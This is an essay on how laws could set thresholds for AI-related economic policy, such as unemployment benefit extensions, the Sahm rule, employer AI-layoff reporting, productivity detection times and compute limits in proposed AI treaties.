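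Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who ran for Congress in 2026, proposed an "AI Dividend" that would pay Americans directly. Bores's *AI Is Moving Fast* lists three conditions, any of which would start it: a sustained fall in labour force participation (the share of adults who have or are looking for work), "wage compression in affected sectors", or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching job growth. Bores wants these conditions to replace political discretion, but he gives no levels or time periods for them, so someone would still have to use discretion to choose those. The campaign's memo, quoted in Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, describes a programme that starts "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers", which would require an estimate of AI's effect.

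OpenAI released its own proposals on 6 April 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* proposes cash, training and wage insurance that would expand when AI-driven disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but again gives no threshold levels.

The most detailed proposal is a bill that Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats released in October. Unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks when the unemployment rate reached 8.5% (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). The draft text, the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), would also make every state offer at least 26 weeks of regular benefits. Neither provision depends on why people lost their jobs. But the bill would also create "Transition Wages",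 up to 26 more weeks of support during retraining, for workers displaced by AI (Senate Finance Committee, 2026, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*). An official would have to decide why each applicant for these wages lost their job, much as officials did under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

### Extended Benefits

The United States already has an automatic trigger based on unemployment. Most states pay regular benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a programme called Extended Benefits, created in 1970, adds 13 weeks in a state when both of these hold:

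insured unemployment rate ≥ 5%

insured unemployment rate ≥ 1.2 × its average in the same weeks of the previous two years

The insured rate is the share of insured workers who are claiming regular benefits, averaged over 13 weeks. States may also adopt a test based on the total unemployment rate, which counts everyone looking for work, whether or not they receive benefits. The test is met when the three-month average of that rate is at least 6.5% and at least 1.1 times its level in the same months of either of the previous two years. If the average reaches 8%, the extension grows from 13 to 20 weeks.

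The insured unemployment rate can stay low in a deep slump. If only three in ten unemployed people claim benefits, it reaches 5% when about 17% of workers are unemployed. Graduates who have never had a job cannot normally claim benefits, so a freeze on hiring young people, of which there are signs in US payroll data, would hardly raise the rate.

The comparison with earlier years can also end an extension while unemployment is still high. Suppose a state's total unemployment rate is 5% in one year and 9% in each of the next three. In the third year, 9% is 1.8 times the rate two years earlier, so the extension continues. In the fourth, it equals the rate in each of the two previous years, so the extension ends although unemployment has not fallen. Long slumps after 2008 had this effect, and in December 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead of two. AI could well cause a lasting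 rise in unemployment, and the current formula would end the extension after two years even if the rate stayed high.

Congress has often added emergency benefits through separate laws, but each law depends on a vote. After the 2008 recession, expanded benefits lapsed during a dispute in Congress while unemployment was nearly 10%, according to Senator Bennet's office (2024).

### The Sahm rule

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed a simpler trigger in 2019, as a way to start payments to households early in a recession. The indicator is:

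Sahm indicator = average unemployment rate over the latest three months − lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months

A value of 0.5 percentage points or more signals a recession. The rule requires no comparison with what unemployment would otherwise have been, and the data arrive within weeks.

The Sahm rule falsely signaled a recession in 2024. The unemployment rates for May, June and July were 4.0%, 4.1% and 4.3%, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average of the previous year was 3.60%, so the indicator stood at 0.53. Sahm said at the time that the indicator was probably overstating the weakness, because immigration had increased the number of people looking for work. The Bureau of Labor Statistics later revised the July rate to 4.2%, which on its own would have lowered the indicator to 0.50, the rule's threshold.

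The rule can also miss a large but slow change. If unemployment rises steadily, the indicator equals the rise over 12 months, so an increase of 0.4 points a year would never trigger the rule, even if it continued for ten years and added four points to the rate.

The U.S. Senate's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), a forerunner of the Wyden bill, would have given a state 13 more weeks of unemployment benefits if it met any of several tests. According to Senator Bennet's office (2025), a state would have qualified if its own or the national unemployment rate averaged 5.5% over three months, if the national rate passed Sahm's test, or if the insured unemployment rate reached 5%. The 5.5% threshold would eventually detect a slow rise in unemployment, and Sahm's test would detect a fast one early. Had the law been in force in August 2024, it would have extended benefits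 without a recession, but only to people who were out of work. That error would have done less harm than mistakenly restricting a technology or taxing an industry.

### When the cause matters

The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* argues that, given the uncertainty about AI, Congress should repair unemployment insurance rather than design aid for people harmed by AI. Ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training as radiologists. If Congress had responded by subsidising radiologists, the money would have gone to a profession that has since grown. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* similarly favours a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

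This argument is persuasive for benefits, since a person without wages needs income whatever the cause. The cause matters more when the policy puts a burden on someone. If a banking crisis caused a recession, a government that taxed AI companies to pay for it would be charging the wrong people. The cause also affects how long help should last. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which workers return to similar jobs, from a lasting fall in demand for human labour, but the unemployment rate looks the same at the start of both.

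Bores would raise the money in ways that mostly don't require attributing economic changes to AI. A tax on commercial use of AI would raise more as use grew, whatever happened to jobs. The government would also hold warrants, or rights to buy shares at a fixed price, in AI companies. If a share trades at $100, a warrant to buy it at $200 pays only once the share is worth more than $200. Bores writes that this would happen when the companies had succeeded in replacing labour, but it would also happen if they made their money by discovering drugs. Warrants therefore measure whether AI companies have become much more valuable, and that increase in value may be a good enough reason to share the gains.

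### Which method could supply each measure

The table lists the proposed measures, the method that could attribute a change in each to AI, and how quickly the official data arrive. An estimate of how much of a change is due to AI would come later than the data, because someone would have to produce it.

| Measure | Method that could attribute a change to AI | First official figure | Later changes |
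|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | Comparison of occupations, plus a model of the whole economy | Early the next month | Yearly seasonal revision, usually 0.1 points or less |
| Labour force participation | The same, after adjusting for age | Early the next month | As for unemployment |
| Wages in affected sectors | Exposure index and difference-in-differences | Early the next month from surveys, five months or more from full employer records | Two monthly revisions of the survey, then a yearly one |
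| AI-driven productivity growth | Growth accounting, or forecasts built on exposure and adoption | About five weeks after the quarter for labour productivity, most of a year for the detailed TFP accounts | Revision within weeks, then whenever GDP changes |
| Labour share | A model that separates automation from profit margins | About five weeks after the quarter | As for productivity |

Labour force participation can fall for reasons unrelated to technology. It dropped from 67.3% in early 2000 to about 62.5% in 2015, largely because the population aged. A trigger based on a "sustained decline" would have started the AI Dividend during those years. Restricting the measure to people aged 25 to 54 removes most of the ageing effect. In mid-2026, employment in that group was near its highest level in decades and the national unemployment rate was 4.2%, according to Fortune (2026), so the narrower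 measure would show no problem. But it would also exclude most of the young workers who seem to have lost ground.

A wage trigger would require deciding which sectors AI has affected, and exposure indices disagree about that. The wage measure could also move in the wrong direction. Suppose an office employs five juniors at $50,000 and five seniors at $100,000, for an average of $75,000. If it stops replacing juniors who leave and ends up with two, average pay rises to about $86,000, although nobody got a raise and three entry-level jobs disappeared. Researchers can avoid this distortion by tracking the same people over time, but that misses graduates who were never hired. The term "wage compression" is also a problem in a statute, because economists use it to mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay, which can happen when low wages rise.

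The productivity condition depends most heavily on attribution. Without the words "AI-driven", it would have started payments in 2002–03, when US productivity grew by roughly 4% a year while employers were still cutting jobs after the dot-com crash. Applying the condition as written would require using growth accounting to estimate AI's contribution to productivity growth, and that estimate depends on what counts as AI.

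The labour share is quick to measure, and Anthropic lists it among the signals to watch. A policy triggered by a record low would already have taken effect, whether automation or higher profit margins caused the decline.

### Asking employers

Some states ask firms directly about AI's role in layoffs instead of relying on statistics. The federal WARN Act and similar state laws require large employers to give advance notice of mass layoffs. Since 2025, New York has asked these employers whether AI is a reason for the layoffs. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) reports that no notice cited AI in the first year. Connecticut began asking a similar question in October 2026. A California law that takes effect in July 2027 requires the state to publish a quarterly summary of jobs lost to technology.

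New York's legislature also passed a bill that might require firms with more than 50 employees to report every year on how AI affects hiring and business practices (Post-Journal, *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement*, 2026). Its sponsors then campaigned for the governor to sign it (New York State Senate, *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act*, 2026). In Congress, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act would require companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. Senators from both parties introduced it in 2025, and a House version followed in June 2026. Giella's survey of these rules, published a month after the November elections, lists no federal bill introduced since the elections. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027.

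While New York counted zero, the consulting firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which tracks announced job cuts nationwide, counted 142,393 that employers had attributed to AI in the first 11 months of 2026, up from 54,694 a year earlier. These made up 21% of all announced cuts. The two counts cover different areas, but they also reflect different incentives, since a company may want to tell investors, but not a labour department, that AI has made it leaner. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella quotes, expects little from the question until states say clearly what counts and whether an answer is mandatory.

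Even if employers answered honestly, their answers would not add up to AI's effect on jobs. An employer would have to know whether it would have cut the same jobs without AI. Layoff reports miss firms that use AI to avoid hiring, and firms that lose customers to a rival using AI would probably blame weak sales. The Challenger figure, about 13,000 a month, is also small compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss each month.

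Such reports could still help decide individual claims, where an official can ask the employer and the dismissed workers for evidence. They would be a poor basis for a national threshold, particularly if crossing it led to a tax on the firms that filed the reports.

### How long a change takes to show

Quarterly productivity growth is erratic. In 2026, it was 0.3% at an annual rate in the first quarter and 4.9% in the third. Swings of that size make a lasting change in the trend hard to see.

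Let *s* be the standard deviation of quarterly growth, a measure of how far a typical quarter lies from the average. The average of *n* quarters has a margin of error of about 1.96 × *s* / √*n* at the usual 95% level. A rise of *d* points stands out from chance when it is larger than that margin, which gives:

quarters needed ≈ (1.96 × s / d)²

With a standard deviation of 2.8 points, detecting a rise of 0.5 points at the 5% significance level takes (1.96 × 2.8 / 0.5)² ≈ 120 quarters, or 30 years. The time needed quadruples each time the rise is halved, so detecting a rise of 2 points takes about 8 quarters.

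The figure of 2.8 is illustrative, not an official statistic. A law would have to specify the period and data series used to calculate it, because the result affects how long it takes to detect the half-point rise. Detection would take about 61 quarters with a standard deviation of 2 points and about 246 with one of 4 points.

The formula is also optimistic because it gives the point at which a true rise has only about an even chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% requires replacing 1.96 with 2.8, which doubles the wait. The formula also assumes that the old trend is known exactly, but economists estimate it from past quarters, which are just as erratic. If the baseline is the 48 quarters from 2008 to 2019, economists could not establish a rise smaller than 1.96 × 2.8 / √48 ≈ 0.8 points, even with unlimited new data.

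Autocorrelation, the tendency of one quarter's growth to resemble or reverse the last one's, also changes the number of quarters needed. If growth in adjacent quarters has a correlation of *r*, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, that number is multiplied by (1 + r) / (1 − r). The 120 quarters become about 223 with a correlation of 0.3 and 80 with a correlation of −0.2. Measurement errors push the correlation below zero, because overstating one quarter's output makes that quarter's growth too high and the next quarter's too low. But productivity also has fast and slow periods that last a decade or more, as after 1995, which push the correlation above zero over long spans. A legal trigger that assumed independent quarters would probably overstate the certainty of the evidence.

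Under the basic formula, the 15 quarters from the start of 2023 to the third quarter of 2026 can establish only a rise of about 1.4 points or more. The pickup over the 2010s is 0.7 to 1.2 points, depending on the dates, so by this test it could be chance, even before considering how much of it AI caused.

### What the scenarios would set off

Two papers from 2026 give effect sizes that can be used in the formula. Korinek and colleagues, writing for Anthropic, describe the US economy in 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, look 30 years ahead at how AI would affect the federal budget. Neither group assigns probabilities. The table uses a deviation of 2.8 points throughout, although TFP may be more or less volatile than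 labour productivity.

| Scenario | Rise in yearly TFP growth (points) | Quarters to establish it | Rise in unemployment (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and colleagues: modest | 0.2 | about 750 | 0.1 |
| Korinek and colleagues: substantial | 1.3 | 18 | 0.8 |
| Korinek and colleagues: extreme | 6.3 | 1 | 8.1 |
| Dynan and colleagues: no job losses | 0.5 | 120 | 0 |
| Dynan and colleagues: job losses, then new jobs | 0.5 | 120 | 1 |
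| Dynan and colleagues: permanent job losses | 1.0 | 30 | 2 |

If AI raised annual productivity growth by half a percentage point and everyone's income rose in proportion, Dynan and colleagues estimate that after three decades GDP would be about 16% higher and federal debt lower by 39% of GDP, provided Congress left policy unchanged. It would take all 30 years to establish that productivity growth had risen. The growth rates in the table's first three scenarios are for the final year, so the substantial scenario would have to keep up its 2030 pace for another four and a half years before the rise could be established.

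In the substantial scenario, output in 2030 is 8.3% higher than without AI, and the labour share falls from 60% to 56.1%, almost as much as it fell in the four decades after 1980. Unemployment is 4.6%, and the country would still be below the first tier of Anthropic's own framework. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9%, which falls in the second or third tier depending on whether the peak it must exceed is that of 1982 or 2020.

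The extreme figure also depends on how fast pay adjusts. If wages in office and professional jobs fell freely, they would be 42% lower in 2030 than without AI, and total unemployment would be 3.1%, below its normal 3.8%. If wages barely moved, unemployment would be 15.2%. A trigger based on unemployment would respond only in the second case, although the technology is the same in both.

People who stop looking for work cause a similar problem. In the harshest scenario of Dynan and colleagues, the country has 6% fewer workers, unemployment rises by 2 points and participation falls by 4. Starting from 4.2%, unemployment would reach about 6.2%. If everyone who lost work kept looking, it would reach about 10%, the level of Anthropic's second tier. The employment rate, the share of the population in work, falls whether or not people who lose work keep looking, so it would be a better main measure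 than unemployment if it were limited to a fixed age range.

Faster change is easier to detect but leaves the legislature less time to respond. Korinek and colleagues find that almost all the difference between their scenarios appears after 2027. A rule that required eight quarters of evidence, counted from the start of 2028, would take effect in 2030, after most of the job losses in the extreme scenario.

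### Revisions and political pressure

The unemployment rate is among the least revised official statistics, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises only its seasonal adjustment. But it comes from a survey of households, and the margin of error in a single month is about 0.2 percentage points. When the true rate is close to a threshold, sampling error can determine whether a policy starts. Averaging the rate over three months reduces this risk.

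A law that relied on a three-month average of the unemployment rate would need a rule for missing months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics did not collect the household survey for October 2025 because of the federal government shutdown, so that month has no official unemployment rate. The law would also need to specify whether the first or the revised figure counts. For benefits, the sensible choice is the first figure, with no repayment if a revision later falls below the threshold, since families will have spent the money.

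Payroll figures are revised much more. On 1 August 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000. President Trump dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and said, without giving evidence, that the figures had been rigged. No money depended directly on those estimates. If a tax on AI companies or large payments to households had depended on them, both the government and the companies would have had more reason to interfere.

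A trigger is harder to manipulate if it uses a fixed formula, because outsiders can repeat the arithmetic, or if it can be checked against a source that another body controls, such as state counts of benefit claims or private payroll records. An estimate of AI's contribution has neither safeguard, so a minister who wanted a lower number could simply appoint an economist whose estimate is lower.

Better data would narrow the range. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI's workforce impacts* (2026) reported that a bipartisan pair of senators called for more of it in July. Anthropic wants more money for statistical agencies, a small government unit to watch for early signals, and a requirement that AI companies report how customers use their models. The reporting requirement would give the government evidence it lacks, but firms whose taxes might depend on that evidence would still hold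 part of the raw data.

### Thresholds in treaties

The main thresholds in proposed AI treaties concern computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty to be led by the United States and China. It would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. The paper mentions unemployment only as another harm that a halt would help prevent. The conditions for lifting the limits depend on progress in making AI safe, not on output or jobs.

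A limit on computing suits the purpose of Scher and colleagues, who fear an AI that escapes human control. Such a system could exist in a laboratory before it had any effect on GDP, so an economic threshold could come too late. A computing limit applies before training starts, and inspectors can check it because advanced chips are expensive and come from few suppliers. The draft would keep any group of chips with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s in monitored facilities. Better algorithms would weaken this limit by getting more out of the same computing, so the draft also restricts research.

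Some existing treaties tie obligations to the size of a country's economy or income, without requiring anyone to establish why it is that size. The United Nations bases its members' dues mainly on their share of world income. The WTO's agreement on subsidies exempts some poor countries from its ban on export subsidies until their income per head reaches $1,000. EU treaties set a reference value of 3% of GDP for budget deficits.

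Governments have reasons to misreport economic data. The economist Luis Martínez compared official growth rates with satellite images of lights at night, and estimated in 2022 that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about a third. Under an AI treaty, the direction of the bias would depend on the treaty's terms. Governments would have reason to understate AI-driven growth if passing a set level required them to slow AI development, and to overstate AI-driven job losses if those losses entitled them to compensation.

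Argentina's 2005 debt restructuring shows how a dispute over an economic trigger can go. Creditors received securities that paid out only if the economy grew by enough. In 2014 the government changed the base year of its GDP figures and put 2013 growth at about 3%, just under the level at which it owed a payment. Investors sued, and in 2023, nine years after the change, the High Court in London ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. That case concerned an ordinary growth rate, under a contract that a court could enforce. States rarely give a court that power over disputes between them, and although inspectors can count a country's chips, they cannot rerun its labour survey.

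AI's effects also cross borders in ways that national statistics record poorly. If an American bank replaces a call centre in Manila with an AI system, the jobs disappear in the Philippines and the profit appears in the United States, so a US trigger based on domestic job losses would not detect the change. Recorded output can also move between countries. Irish GDP grew by about 26% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies had shifted assets there. An AI company that moved the legal ownership of its models could push one country over a growth threshold and keep another below it, even if AI use had not changed in either.
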